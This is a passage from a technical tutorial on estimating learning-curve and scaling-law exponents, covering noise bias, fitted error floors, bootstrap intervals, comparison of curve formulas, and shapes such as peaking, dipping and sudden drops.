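With 10% noise, the standard error is 0.034 for six doubling sizes, where the sum is 8.41, and 0.065 for four, where the sum is 2.40. The formula assumes that the floor is known, the errors are independent and the relative noise is the same at every size. If the noise differs between sizes, each point should have a weight of 1/r².

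Extending the range of training-set sizes reduces the standard error of the exponent more than adding sizes within the range. A seventh size, twice the largest, lowers it from 0.034 to 0.027. Achieving the same reduction with sizes between the original six would take five more.

Refitting over different ranges is a useful check on whether the curve is a power law, because a power law's fitted slope should stay about the same as the range grows. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) fits a line to the first five points of a language model's curve, then to the first six, and so on, with a bootstrap interval each time. It compares these slopes with an exponent predicted from separate measurements of the language.

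### Small errors and zeros

Taking logarithms of noisy error measurements biases their average downward, because a measurement at half the true value lowers the logarithm by 0.69, while one at 1.5 times the true value raises it by only 0.41. The bias is about r²/2, where r is the relative noise. It hardly matters at 10% noise, where it is 0.005, but it reaches about 0.13 at 50%. On a test set of fixed size, relative noise grows with N because better models make fewer mistakes, so the bias lowers the right-hand end of the curve and makes the exponent too large.

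A measured error of zero has no logarithm. Kadie (1995), in *Seer*, a thesis on software that models learning curves, gives the example of an imperfect classifier that happens to get five out of five test cases right. Leaving out such runs biases the estimate in the opposite direction. The table shows the combined effect of dropping the zeros and averaging the logarithms of the other runs.

| Expected mistakes per run | Runs with no mistakes | Plotted error compared with the true one |
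|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0 | 0.5% too low |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5% too low |
| 3 | 5% | 9% too low |
| 1 | 37% | 42% too high |

It is better to average the error rates before taking the logarithm. With one expected mistake per run and 20 independent runs, the bias is then under 3%.

Kadie avoids logarithms of measured errors altogether by fitting the counts of mistakes with maximum likelihood. If a model trained on N examples makes k mistakes on T test cases, the fit chooses the curve R(N) that maximises the sum over all runs of

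k·ln R(N) + (T − k)·ln(1 − R(N))

A run without mistakes contributes a finite term, T·ln(1 − R(N)), to the log-likelihood. On 2,048 test cases, such a run has a probability of 13% if the true risk is 0.1% and 1.7% if it is 0.2%, so it is evidence that the risk is low.

Fitting counts of mistakes also models the noise correctly. Ordinary least squares treats a 20-point miss as equally likely whether the model predicts 30% accuracy or 99%, but the variance of a count shrinks as the error rate falls. Kadie's software can also account for variation in risk between training sets. However, the likelihood treats all test results as independent, so the intervals will be too narrow if the counts come from repeated cross-validation.

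### Fitting the floor as well

When the floor is unknown, the usual method is a weighted non-linear fit. It chooses a, b and c to minimise

Σ (Eᵢ − c − a·Nᵢ^(−b))² / σᵢ²

where Eᵢ is the average error at size Nᵢ and σᵢ is its standard error. The fit assumes that the errors are independent and roughly Gaussian. An average of zero causes no problem in itself. But if the experimenter also estimates σᵢ from those mistake-free runs, it is zero and the point gets infinite weight. Calculating σᵢ from the fitted curve, and repeating the fit until it settles, solves this.

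Weights estimated from only a few runs are also unreliable. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of AI agents that learn from rewards, used six sizes and estimated each σᵢ from three random seeds. With Gaussian noise, a variance estimated from three values has a 9.5% chance of being less than a tenth of the true variance, which would give that point more than ten times its proper weight. With six sizes, there is a 45% chance that this happens to at least one of them. Fitting a smooth curve to the variances before using them as weights makes this much less likely.

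The researchers found the floor c with a simple search over 400 values between −0.5 and 1. For each value, they fitted a weighted straight line to log(E − c) against log N, which needs no further search, and they kept the value with the smallest weighted residual. A plot of that residual against c shows how well the data determine the floor. But the weights should change with c, because the noise in log(E − c) is σ/(E − c). With fixed weights, the residuals shrink as c decreases, because subtracting a very negative number makes all the logarithms nearly equal, and this biases the search toward floors that are too low. The effect was small in this case, since a direct fit to the raw losses changed the three reported exponents by at most 0.006.

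A general-purpose optimiser can stop at a poor solution, so it needs several starting points and sensible limits on the parameters. Ding restricted b to between 0 and 3 and, for classification, c to between 0 and 1. Fits that end on a limit should be checked. For logistic regression on a dataset of 1,000 German credit records, the best-fitting floor, c, was exactly zero and the exponent was 0.038. According to that fit, reaching an error of 0.15 would take 2.8 billion records. The data had too little curvature to distinguish a slow decline from a floor, and the limit on c determined the result.

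### Fixing the exponent at 1

A different approach assumes the 1/N rate and tests whether the curve has the right shape:

R(N) = B / (N + s)

Here B is the prefactor and s is a shift in the training-set size. The excess risk of least squares with Gaussian inputs has exactly this form, with s = −(d + 1). Cohn and Tesauro used the shifted form in experiments with neural networks in the early 1990s.

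Under the shifted form, 1/R(N) equals (N + s)/B, so plotting 1/R(N) against N on linear axes should give a straight line with slope 1/B. If the plot bends, the shifted form is wrong. A straight line is consistent with a 1/N rate at large N, but this test gives no fitted exponent to report. The form also assumes that the error falls to zero as N grows. Adding a constant c removes that assumption, but 1/R(N) is then no longer linear in N.

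The shift matters most when N is not much larger than s. The local slope of the shifted form is N/(N + s), which is only 1/2 at N = s. With s = 100 and training sets of 50 to 1,600 examples, a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.71, even though the error eventually falls as 1/N.

### How precise the exponent is

The standard error of 0.034 for six sizes assumes the floor is known. The table shows the effect of fitting the floor as well, for a curve with b = 1 and independent noise of 10% of the excess risk at each size.

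| Doubling sizes | Range of N | Standard error, floor known | Standard error, floor fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8-fold | 0.065 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 32-fold | 0.034 | 0.081 |
| 8 | 128-fold | 0.022 | 0.042 |

With four sizes and a fitted floor, an interval of two standard errors runs from 0.54 to 1.46, which nearly includes the square-root rate. The exponent is hard to estimate because a higher floor with a larger exponent gives almost the same curve over a short range. The estimate is less precise when error falls slowly, because the curve ends further from its floor. With six sizes, the standard error is 0.14 if b is 1/2, compared with 0.081 if b is 1.

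The errors at different training-set sizes can also be correlated. If all the excess risks are off by the same percentage, the slope does not change. If they are all off by the same absolute amount, a fitted floor absorbs the difference. Correlations that fade with distance do affect the slope. Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring sizes, 0.25 between sizes two doublings apart, and so on. With six sizes and a known floor, the true standard error of the slope rises from 0.034 to 0.041. A least-squares program that estimates the noise from the scatter around the line will report about 0.026, because neighbouring points move together, which reduces the scatter. With a fitted floor, the true standard error is 0.080 and the reported one about 0.056.

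These figures don't include the variation that arises when different people run the same experiment. Among the 127 students who followed Ding's protocol, the exponents for a given method and dataset had a standard deviation that averaged 14% of the mean, mostly because the students prepared the data differently. The spread was under 5% in about half of the cases and over 30% in a seventh, where Ding suspects bugs. He suggests not trusting a difference between two published exponents unless it is at least 15% of the exponent.

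### An interval from whole curves

The points on a cross-validated curve all come from the same pool of data, so a confidence interval for the exponent should be computed by resampling whole curves, as the bootstrap in the previous section does.

1. Fit the measured curve to get the estimate of b.
2. Run the whole experiment on a new bootstrap pool.
3. Refit the new curve from scratch, with the same starting points, limits and method of weighting.
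4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times.
5. Shift the resampled exponents so that their average equals the estimate from step 1, which corrects for the flatter bootstrap curves. The middle 95% of the shifted values is the interval.

For the 5-fold plan with 300 fits per curve, this takes 30,000 fits. Using the resampling only to estimate the covariances between sizes needs fewer pools, and therefore fewer fits. The experimenter then adds random noise with those covariances to the fitted curve and refits the curve, thousands of times if necessary, without training another model.

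Published intervals often come from simpler schemes that miss some of the uncertainty. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, each resample drew six sizes and three seeds, with replacement, from the original six sizes and three seeds. About a quarter of such draws contain three or fewer different sizes, and a three-parameter curve can usually pass exactly through three points. The sizes are also a design choice, so there is no reason to treat them as random. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the three-parameter formula, then refitted it 4,000 times, randomly flipping the signs of the residuals each time. This captures only the scatter around the curve, so it misses errors that neighbouring points share.

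The refits also have to converge. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes a reanalysis of Chinchilla, a 2022 study of language models that reported very narrow bootstrap intervals. The reanalysis found that the study's optimiser had stopped too early on the resampled data. An optimiser that barely moves from its starting point returns nearly the same exponent each time.

### Testing 1/N against other formulas

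To test whether the exponent b is 1, the experimenter can fit the curve once with b fixed at 1 and once with b free, then compare the weighted sums of squares. Freeing b always lowers the sum, but if the noise is independent and the true exponent is 1, the drop exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. If the points are correlated, the experimenter can find the right threshold by generating synthetic curves from the b = 1 fit, with the estimated covariances, and fitting both formulas to each one.

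R², the share of variance that a fit explains, is a poor guide to whether the exponent is right. The invented curve from the first section, 0.1 + 10/N, has an exponent of 1. Fitted to its noise-free values at the six sizes from 50 to 1,600, a formula with a free floor and an exponent of 0.75 has an R² of 0.991, and one with an exponent of 0.5 still reaches 0.961. The fitted floor compensates for the wrong exponent by falling from 0.1 to 0.083 and 0.049 respectively.

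The same thing happens with real curves. Rubachev and colleagues fitted one exponent per dataset, shared by all the methods they tested on it, and the average R² fell by less than 0.01 on seven of eight datasets. Ding found similarly small losses when each method had one exponent across all datasets. But the Akaike information criterion, which weighs the quality of a fit against its number of parameters, strongly favoured separate exponents. When Ding simulated curves with clearly different exponents, sharing one exponent reduced R² by about as little as it did in the real data.

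Formulas that are not special cases of one another need a different test. The clearest is to fit each formula to the errors at the smaller training-set sizes and compare its predictions with the measured errors at the largest sizes. Viering and Loog recommend splitting the points of a learning curve this way because a formula can overfit a curve just as a model can overfit its data. Mohr and van Rijn add that the formula that best fits the measured points may not best predict new ones.

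The next table does this for the same noise-free curve. Each formula is fitted to the errors at N = 50, 100, 200 and 400, and then used to predict the error at N = 1,600. The actual error at that size is 0.106.

| Formula | Typical miss on the fitted points | Prediction at N = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| c + a/N | 0 | 0.106 |
| c + a·N^(−b) | 0 | 0.106 |
| c + a·e^(−kN) | 0.004 | 0.129 |
| c − a·ln N | 0.019 | −0.008 |
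| Error at N = 400, repeated | – | 0.125 |

The exponential is within half a percentage point of the errors it was fitted to, a difference that could be mistaken for noise, but it levels off too early. The logarithm predicts a negative error rate. Repeating the last measured error is a useful baseline, because a formula that predicts no better has no value for extrapolation.

Held-out training-set sizes from the same pool are not fully independent evidence, because an unlucky pool affects all of them. Repeating the comparison on each resampled curve shows how often the winner changes.

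The choice of formula also determines what the fitted numbers mean. *SpiderNets* (2025) trained vision models to predict how much fear people feel when viewing unpleasant images, and fitted a weighted exponential with a floor to the errors at seven dataset sizes. The rate in that formula is a decay per training example, so it is not comparable to the exponent of a power law.

### Earlier comparisons of formulas

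Several studies compared formulas on real learning curves from decision trees and other classical methods, and they disagreed about which was best. Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, used the decision-tree program C4.5 on 14 datasets. According to Viering and Loog, a power law without a floor fitted best on 12 of them. Gu, Hu and Liu (2001), in *Modelling Classification Performance for Large Data Sets*, used larger datasets, added logistic regression, and included formulas with up to four parameters. The power law with a floor extrapolated best overall.

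Brumen, Rozman and colleagues (2014), in *Best-Fit Learning Curve Model for the C4.5 Algorithm*, reached the opposite conclusion from many more datasets. They ran C4.5 on 121 datasets, measuring the error by 10-fold cross-validation on 50 examples, then 60, 70 and so on up to the full dataset. All four formulas gave statistically significant fits on 86 of the datasets. The exponential had the lowest squared error on 64 of these, the power law on 13, a straight line on 6 and the logarithm on 3.

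This result is weak evidence of how well each formula predicts, because the researchers judged each formula on the same points used to fit it. The evenly spaced sizes also put most of the points at the flat right-hand end of the curve. The advantage of the exponential seems to disappear on longer curves. Nine of the 86 datasets have more than 1,000 training sizes each. Among these, Brumen and colleagues report a higher R² for the power law on five, for the exponential on three, and equal values on one.

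The first Learning Curves Database, LCDB 1.0 (2022), which preceded the one by Yan and colleagues, covered 20 learners on about 200 datasets. Four-parameter formulas did best. One of them, POW4, is a power law with a floor and a shift in N, so it combines the two formulas described above. Power laws often fitted well, but two other four-parameter formulas did better when enough of the curve was available for fitting.

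In the bachelor's thesis *In Search of Best Learning Curve Model*, Nguyen (2022) tested 16 formulas on the LCDB curves by fitting the early part of each curve and predicting the rest. POW4 had the best average rank for classification, but no formula had a lower average error than repeating the last measured value. On curves rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that baseline had an average error of 0.20, compared with 0.26 for POW4 and 0.31 for both the three-parameter power law and the exponential with a floor. A few very poor extrapolations raised POW4's average error, but average rank doesn't reflect the size of such errors.

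Some curves do not fit any formula of this kind well. When Yan and colleagues fitted POW4 to their newer database, the typical squared error of the fit was more than ten times larger on curves where the generalisation error rose at some point than on curves where it only fell. None of these comparisons tested the 1/N prediction, because they left the exponent free and only compared how well different families of formulas fitted.

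### Different parameters, equally good fits

Even with the right formula, several sets of parameters may fit the same data. Mlodozeniec and Frei studied this for scaling laws, which predict the loss of large neural networks from their size and the amount of training data. The standard formula has five parameters: a floor, and a prefactor and an exponent for each of the two quantities. Researchers usually start an optimiser from a grid of initial values and keep the best result.

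On four published sets of training runs, results from a grid close to the standard one had fitting errors 2% to 180% above the true minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei then looked for other parameters that fitted at least as well, and compared their predictions at 300 times the largest amount of compute in the data. The predicted compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

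Better optimisation does not remove the ambiguity. In a synthetic example with a three-parameter law, two fits within 1% of the smallest possible fitting error predicted compute requirements that differed by a factor of 75.

To find the true minimum, they rewrote the formula so that increasing any parameter can only increase the prediction. With one variable x, the smallest size x₀ and the exponent α, the law becomes

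E + C·r^(ln(x/x₀)), with C = A·x₀^(−α) and r = e^(−α)

where E is the floor and A the prefactor. For any box of parameter values, the two opposite corners then give the lowest and highest possible predictions, and so a lower limit on the fitting error anywhere in the box. The algorithm discards boxes that cannot contain the best fit and splits the others until the remaining gap is as small as the user wants. A similar search finds the highest and lowest predictions among all the nearly optimal fits. For the three-parameter law, each of these limits took less than a minute to compute.

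The three-parameter law is the learning-curve formula with different letters, so the same method and the same trade-off between floor and exponent apply. The factors of 14 to 146 do not apply, because they come from a formula with two more parameters and from a much longer extrapolation than a rate experiment needs.

The 1% tolerance needs changing as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei had one training run for each point, and their analysis leaves out random variation between runs. An experimenter with repeated measurements can base the tolerance on the noise. With six sizes, three parameters and independent errors, the smallest weighted sum of squares averages 3. Values of b within one standard error of the best estimate raise it by up to 1, or about a third, so the set of plausible fits is much wider than the set within 1% of the best one.

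### The smallest difference a dataset can resolve

Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, asked how close two exponents can be before no method of analysis can tell them apart. His subject is power laws such as the relation between a city's population and its total income, where competing theories predict exponents that differ by only 0.05 to 0.1. Each system has its own unknown prefactor, and its deviations from the power law may be correlated over time. The smallest detectable difference, at a confidence of two standard errors, is

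δ = 2/√S

where S adds up how much the logarithm of each system's size varies around its own average, with each variation weighted by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the deviations. If the deviations are independent with standard deviation r, S is the sum in the straight-line formula divided by r². The limit is then two standard errors of the best possible straight-line fit.

For a single learning curve with a known floor and 10% independent noise, S is 841 for six training-set sizes, each double the last, which gives a limit of 0.069. For four sizes, S is 240 and the limit is 0.13. Kirkley's formula does not include a floor. If the experimenter has to estimate one, the standard errors in the earlier table give corresponding limits of 0.16 and 0.46.

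He also shows that if each system appears at only one size and the prefactors are unknown, S is zero and the data contain no information about the exponent. For example, comparing US metropolitan areas with one another gives an exponent of 1.07 for income, but following the same areas as they grow from 1969 to 2019 gives 1.01, which is consistent with simple proportion. Likewise, plotting published error rates from many datasets against their sizes cannot show how fast the error falls with N, because each dataset has its own prefactor and floor.

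The warning about correlated errors also applies to learning curves. Kirkley found that treating the cities' deviations as independent overstated the precision of the income exponent sixfold. His estimates of how long a record must be do not apply, because an experimenter can choose the training sizes and repeat the measurements. He calculates that separating exponents 0.05 apart takes about two decades of data on 381 cities, and centuries or more for a single city, because nobody can choose how fast a city grows.

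The formula is therefore most useful for working out, before the experiment, how much noise the design can tolerate. Assuming independent errors, the table gives the largest relative noise per point at which an experiment can still distinguish b = 1 from b = 0.9.

| Doubling sizes | Noise allowed, floor known | Noise allowed, floor fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.7% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 14% | 6.1% |
| 8 | 22% | 12% |

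## How a finite experiment gives the wrong rate

A measured exponent can be wrong even in an experiment without measurement noise. Least squares is a good test case because its learning curve is known exactly. With Gaussian inputs the excess risk is σ²d/(N − d − 1), which is 20/(N − 21) for 20 features and a noise variance of 1. The error floor is 1 and the true asymptotic rate is 1/N. The table lists the exact excess risk at six doubling sizes, with the local slope between each size and the one in the row above.

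| N | Excess risk | Slope of the excess risk | Slope of the total risk | Slope with the floor 0.01 too high | Slope with the floor 0.01 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.053 | – | – | – | – |
| 80 | 0.339 | 1.63 | 0.62 | 1.66 | 1.61 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 1.24 | 0.23 | 1.30 | 1.18 |
| 320 | 0.067 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| 640 | 0.032 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| 1,280 | 0.016 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 0.71 |

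A straight line through all six points on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 1.19 with the correct floor, about 1.4 with the floor too high, 1.06 with the floor too low, and 0.18 for the total risk. The value of 1.06 is closest to the truth, but only because including the small sizes raises the exponent and the low floor lowers it.

### A wrong or missing floor

If an experimenter sets the floor too high by δ, the apparent excess is E − δ, where E is the true excess, and its local slope is the true slope multiplied by E/(E − δ). The error in the slope therefore depends on the size of δ relative to E. In the table, 0.01 is only 1% of the floor but 63% of the excess at N = 1,280.

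A wrong floor therefore barely changes the curve at small training sizes but bends it increasingly at large ones. A slope that keeps getting steeper at the largest sizes suggests that the floor is too high, and one that keeps getting flatter suggests that it is too low or missing. To check, the experimenter can raise and lower the floor by its standard error and refit. If the exponent changes by more than its error bar, the error bar is too small.

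To keep the last slope in the table within about 5% of its true value, the experimenter must know the floor to within 0.0008. Estimating the floor that precisely from the squared errors of the true function would take about 3 million test cases.

A simulation can avoid the floor. For the same least-squares model, *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) defines the excess risk as the average of (ŵ − w)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w), where ŵ is the vector of estimated weights, w is the vector of true weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The experimenter knows w and Σ, so the calculation needs no test set. For learners without such a formula, it helps to test the trained model and the true function on the same cases and average the difference between their losses. At N = 1,280 in the example, the difference has about a thirtieth of the variance of the loss.

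With real data the floor is unknown, and some published scaling laws leave it out. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* includes a refit of six Pythia models, which are language models of different sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (pieces of text). N there is the number of parameters in the model, not the number of examples, but the formula has the same shape. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. An extra parameter always improves a fit, but with six points a useless one would lower the squared error by only about a quarter on average. The researchers expect that the exponent of 0.07 published by Henighan and colleagues in 2020 is too small because that fit also left out the floor.

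Their refit is strong evidence that the curve bends on logarithmic axes, but weaker evidence for any particular exponent, because different combinations of floor and exponent fit the data similarly well.

### Sizes that are too small

For least squares with d features, the local slope of the curve at size N is N/(N − d − 1). This is within 5% of its final value of 1 only when N is at least 21(d + 1), or 441 examples for 20 features. At smaller N, the curve falls more than 5% faster than its final rate.

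Mourtada's lower bound for linear problems implies that the excess at N = 40 is at least 0.95 for any input distribution, compared with 1.05 for Gaussian inputs. The wrong rate is therefore not due to the choice of Gaussian inputs.

When the sizes are too small, the slopes drift at the left-hand end and settle at the right, the reverse of what a wrong floor does. (Too little tuning at small sizes also steepens the left-hand end.) The check is to drop the smallest sizes one at a time and refit. For the least-squares curve with the correct floor, this gives:

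| Sizes used | Fitted exponent without noise | Standard error with 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1,280 | 1.19 | 0.034 |
| 80 to 1,280 | 1.10 | 0.046 |
| 160 to 1,280 | 1.06 | 0.065 |
| 320 to 1,280 | 1.04 | 0.10 |

Someone who kept all six sizes would report 1.19 ± 0.03 and reject the correct rate. Dropping the smallest sizes removes the bias but also discards information. With 10% noise, starting the fit at N = 160 gives the smallest overall error.

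Refitting doesn't help if every training set in the experiment is too small. Viering and Loog describe such a case from work on Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method that treats the unknown function as a draw from a known random process. With one feature and the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, whose graph is as jagged as a random walk, the average error falls as 1/N while it is well above the noise variance, but only as 1/√N once it is well below.

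At first the method mostly interpolates between neighbouring training points, and the gaps between them shrink as 1/N. Later, noise in the individual outputs matters, so the method has to average over many neighbours, which blurs a jagged function. If the noise variance is a hundred-thousandth of the function's own variance, the change comes at around 100,000 examples. An experiment with 50 to 1,600 examples would find a steady slope close to 1, and refitting within that range would not reveal that the final exponent is 1/2.

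Sollich and Halees used the rule of thumb that a learning curve hasn't reached its final regime while the excess risk is larger than the noise level. But a curve can pass this test before it reaches that regime. For example, the least-squares excess risk drops below the noise variance at N = 42, where the local slope is still 2.

### A hidden logarithm

Some theories predict (log N)/N instead of 1/N. This is the worst-case rate for some learners that pick any classifier consistent with the data, and Viering and Loog also list it for Gaussian process regression on very smooth functions. The local slope of (ln N)/N is

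1 − 1/ln N

which is 0.78 at N = 100, 0.86 at N = 1,000 and 0.93 at a million. If the formula contains ln(N/V), where V is the VC dimension, the effect is larger. With V = 20, the slope at N = 1,000 is 0.74.

A straight-line fit to (ln N)/N on a log-log plot, at six sizes doubling from 50 to 1,600, gives an exponent of 0.82, and every point is within 3% of the line. With 10% noise, the curve is indistinguishable from a true power law. The slope rises with N, but so slowly that it reaches 0.95 only at about 500 million examples, so dropping the small sizes barely helps.

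A better check is to multiply the excess risk by N and plot the result against ln N. A 1/N curve becomes a flat line, and a (ln N)/N curve becomes a rising straight line. A power law with exponent 0.82 also rises, along a slightly bent line, so over a short range the plot can rule out a pure 1/N rate without showing which of the other two is correct. They separate at larger N, and at a million examples the fitted power law predicts an excess risk 1.8 times larger than (ln N)/N does. Until an experiment reaches that range, an exponent of 0.82 is compatible with a 1/N rate with a logarithmic factor.

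### Sums of power laws

An error can have several sources that shrink at different rates. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proves what a single fit measures in that case. In the paper, N is a proxy for a model's capability, such as its number of parameters, and the plotted quantity is the effort needed to keep the model's failures below a fixed limit. That effort usually grows with N, but the algebra works for exponents of either sign, so it also covers errors that fall with N.

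Suppose the excess risk is a sum of terms a_i·N^(−b_i) with positive a_i. The proposition then has three parts:

- The local slope at N is an average of the exponents b_i, in which each term's weight is its share of the total at N.
- As N grows, the slowest-falling term takes over. The local slope falls, and its rate of fall per unit of ln N equals the weighted variance of the exponents.
- A straight-line fit on logarithmic axes averages the local slopes inside its window, so it overstates how fast the error will fall beyond the window.

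If the error is 10/N + 0.1/√N, its local slope on a log-log plot falls in magnitude from 0.96 to 0.87 between 50 and 1,600 examples. A straight line fitted over that range gives 0.92, which is easy to mistake for 1/N with a little noise. The local slope falls further to 0.75 at 10,000 examples and 0.55 at a million, where the error is five times what the fitted line predicts.

Canale found a similar drift in real measurements on language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The computation needed to train away a set of risky stated dispositions grew with an exponent of 0.48 over the whole range, but the local slopes rose towards 1 among the largest models. Canale recommends reporting the last local slope next to the fitted exponent, which is sensible for learning curves too, although a single local slope is much noisier than a fit.

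The same proposition explains two columns of the least-squares table. The total risk includes a floor, which is a power law with exponent zero, so its slopes fall towards zero. For N above 21, the excess risk 20/(N − 21) equals 20/N + 420/N² + 8,820/N³ + …, a sum of power laws with exponents 1, 2, 3 and upwards. Its slope therefore approaches 1 from above.

In a sum of positive terms, the local slopes can only fall as N grows. If they rise by more than noise can explain, the cause must be something else, such as a floor that is too high or a logarithm.

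### Measuring the distance to the wrong target

Theory usually describes how fast an estimate approaches the true population value. An experimenter with one dataset may instead measure how fast it approaches the estimate from the full dataset, and this distance shrinks faster.

Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025) ran into this problem in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*. They used a formula with six fitted numbers to adjust the output probabilities of a neural network that sorts viruses used in gene therapy into three types by their cargo. To see how fast the fit settles, they drew 100, 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 examples from a pool of 1,241, refitted the six numbers, and measured their distance from the fit on all 1,241, repeating this 1,000 times at each size. Theory predicts that the distance to the population values falls as N^(−1/2).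 The measured exponent was 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.11.

The pool explains the difference. For a simple average, the typical distance between a subset of size N and the full pool of M is proportional to

√(1/N − 1/M)

which reaches zero at N = M because the subset then is the pool. With M = 1,241, this formula matches all five of the published distances to within 3% after choosing a single constant. A straight line through its values at the five sizes has a slope of 0.80. So an ordinary square-root rate, measured against the wrong target, accounts for nearly all of the 0.82. Das and colleagues list the mismatch among their caveats, but they also suggest that the structure of the problem speeds up learning, and their data don't require that explanation.

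The 0.82 also cannot be compared directly with the 1/N prediction, because it describes a distance between parameters, while the prediction is about the loss, which depends on the square of that distance.

Learning curves have the same problem when the experimenter takes the error at the largest training size as the error floor. In the least-squares example, subtracting the risk at N = 1,280 from the other risks raises the slope between N = 320 and N = 640 from 1.05 to 1.63. For a 1/N curve, the slope at size N is too large by a factor of M/(M − N), where M is the size of the reference training set. It is within 5% of the truth only if the reference set is at least 21 times as large as the sizes in the fit. The distance between models trained on two subsets that share no examples falls at the true rate, so measuring it provides a check that needs no reference set.

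### Peaks

Unlike the curves discussed so far, some learning curves rise over part of their range, even when averaged over every possible training set. An exponent fitted to such a curve means little.

A peak near N = d is the best understood case. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, studied least squares with fewer examples than features. Many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the shortest of them. For uncorrelated Gaussian features with variance 1 and a large number of features d, the excess risk for N below d is approximately

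(1 − N/d)·‖w‖² + σ²·N/(d − N)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared true weights. The first term falls as the data reveal more of the true weights. The second describes the effect of noise, and it grows without limit as N approaches d. Above d, the excess is the usual one for least squares, about σ²d/(N − d) for large d, which also grows without limit close to d.

Noise raises the error so much near N = d because the method can learn a new weight only from the part of a new input that points in a direction the earlier inputs did not cover. The average squared length of that part is d − N. When d − N is small, the method has to divide by a very small number to fit the new output exactly, which amplifies the noise in that output. The noise does less harm when N is far below d, because each input has a large part in new directions, and when N is far above d, because the method no longer has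 to fit every output exactly.

With d = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and ‖w‖² = 1, the excess risk falls from 0.51 at 500 examples to 0.19 at 900. It then rises to 1.0 at both 990 and 1,010 examples, before falling to 0.10 at 1,100 and 0.01 at 2,000.

A coarse grid of training-set sizes can miss such a peak. At 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400 examples, the excess risk in this example only falls, but the local slopes are 1.3, 3.8, 1.9 and 1.3. A slope far above any predicted rate, followed by a gradual return towards that rate, is a sign that the curve is coming down from a peak. The table for 20 features starts steeply for the same reason, as 40 examples is just past the peak at 20.

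An experimenter can check for the peak by adding a few training-set sizes on both sides of N = d, and can avoid it by starting the fit well beyond that point. Viering and Loog note that a peak can also occur where N equals the number of parameters instead of the number of input features, so with a neural network the experimenter may not know where to look. A ridge penalty can remove the peak. With uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best penalty removes it completely, but the result is sensitive to the choice of penalty.

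### Curves that get worse with more data

In dipping, the error reaches its minimum at some finite training size, then rises and never returns to that minimum. This can happen when the model class does not contain the best possible rule and the learner minimises something other than the plotted error.

The error of a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns a new point to the class with the closer average, can rise with training-set size. Suppose the two classes are equally common and all negative examples are at x = 0, while positive examples are at x = 1 with probability 0.9 and at x = −20 with probability 0.1. The rule "positive if x is above one half" has an error rate of 5%. With one training example per class, the learner usually finds this rule, and its expected error is 9%. With more data, the examples at −20 pull the positive average below zero, and the learner starts to classify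 x = 1 as negative. The expected error is 31% with ten examples per class, 40% with twenty, and 45% in the limit. The excess risk over this 45% floor is negative at all three finite sizes, so no positive prefactor can describe the curve.

Dipping depends on a mismatch between what the learner minimises and what the experimenter measures. In *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) proved that more data can increase the expected loss even when the learner minimises the same loss that the experimenter measures. Their result covers linear models without an intercept that minimise the squared, absolute or hinge loss. For any training size, there is a distribution and a larger training size at which adding one more example increases the expected loss.

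Their constructions rely on a rare example far from the origin. Suppose the learner fits a line through the origin by least squares. Nearly all examples have x = 0.1 and y = 1, while one in 10,000 has x = 1 and y = 1. The expected squared error is 0.0082 with one training example and 0.0101 with 99. The lowest error such a line can achieve is 0.0080, so the excess risk grows more than tenfold. Each additional example raises the chance that the training set contains a rare point, which pulls the line far from the common ones. It takes about 100 common examples to outweigh a single rare one. If the common examples are at x = 0.01 and the rare ones are rarer still, the error rises for about 10,000 examples.

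This problem has only one weight to fit, so peaking cannot be the cause. Loog and colleagues also found learners that never get worse with more data, such as one that estimates the mean of a Gaussian with known covariance from data in a bounded region.

A Bayesian learner's curve can rise at first because its prior happens to give a good prediction. In an example that Viering and Loog describe, the learner estimates a coin's probability of heads, starting from a uniform prior. If the coin is fair, the prediction before any tosses is exactly right, so the excess log loss is zero. The loss rises to 0.059 after one toss and 0.072 after two, then starts to fall, approaching 1/(2N). A penalty that happens to favour the right answer can have the same effect.

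### Sudden drops

A learning curve can also stay flat for a long time and then drop. Viering and Loog give an example with 100 features. The first 99 are pure noise with variance 1, and the last is the label, coded −1 or +1, divided by 100. A linear classifier that fits the training labels with the shortest possible weight vector could get every case right by using the last feature alone, but this would take a large weight. With fewer than about 100 examples, it can fit the labels with smaller weights on the noise features, so the error stays high until N reaches 100 and then drops sharply.

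When the error stays flat and then drops sharply as the training set grows, a fit to the flat part gives an exponent near zero, and a fit that spans the drop gives a very large one. Neither fit measures the rate after the drop. The only reliable protection is to test the fit on larger training sets that were left out of it, because nothing in the flat part indicates where the drop will come. Physicists who study simple networks have found many such transitions in theory, mostly in the limit of infinitely many features and examples, and they expect more gradual changes in practice.

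### How often real curves misbehave

Yan and colleagues built their database, LCDB 1.1, partly to find out how common these shapes are. Its predecessor, LCDB 1.0, had concluded that the large majority of curves were well behaved, but it used a grid of training sizes four times coarser and compared only neighbouring sizes.

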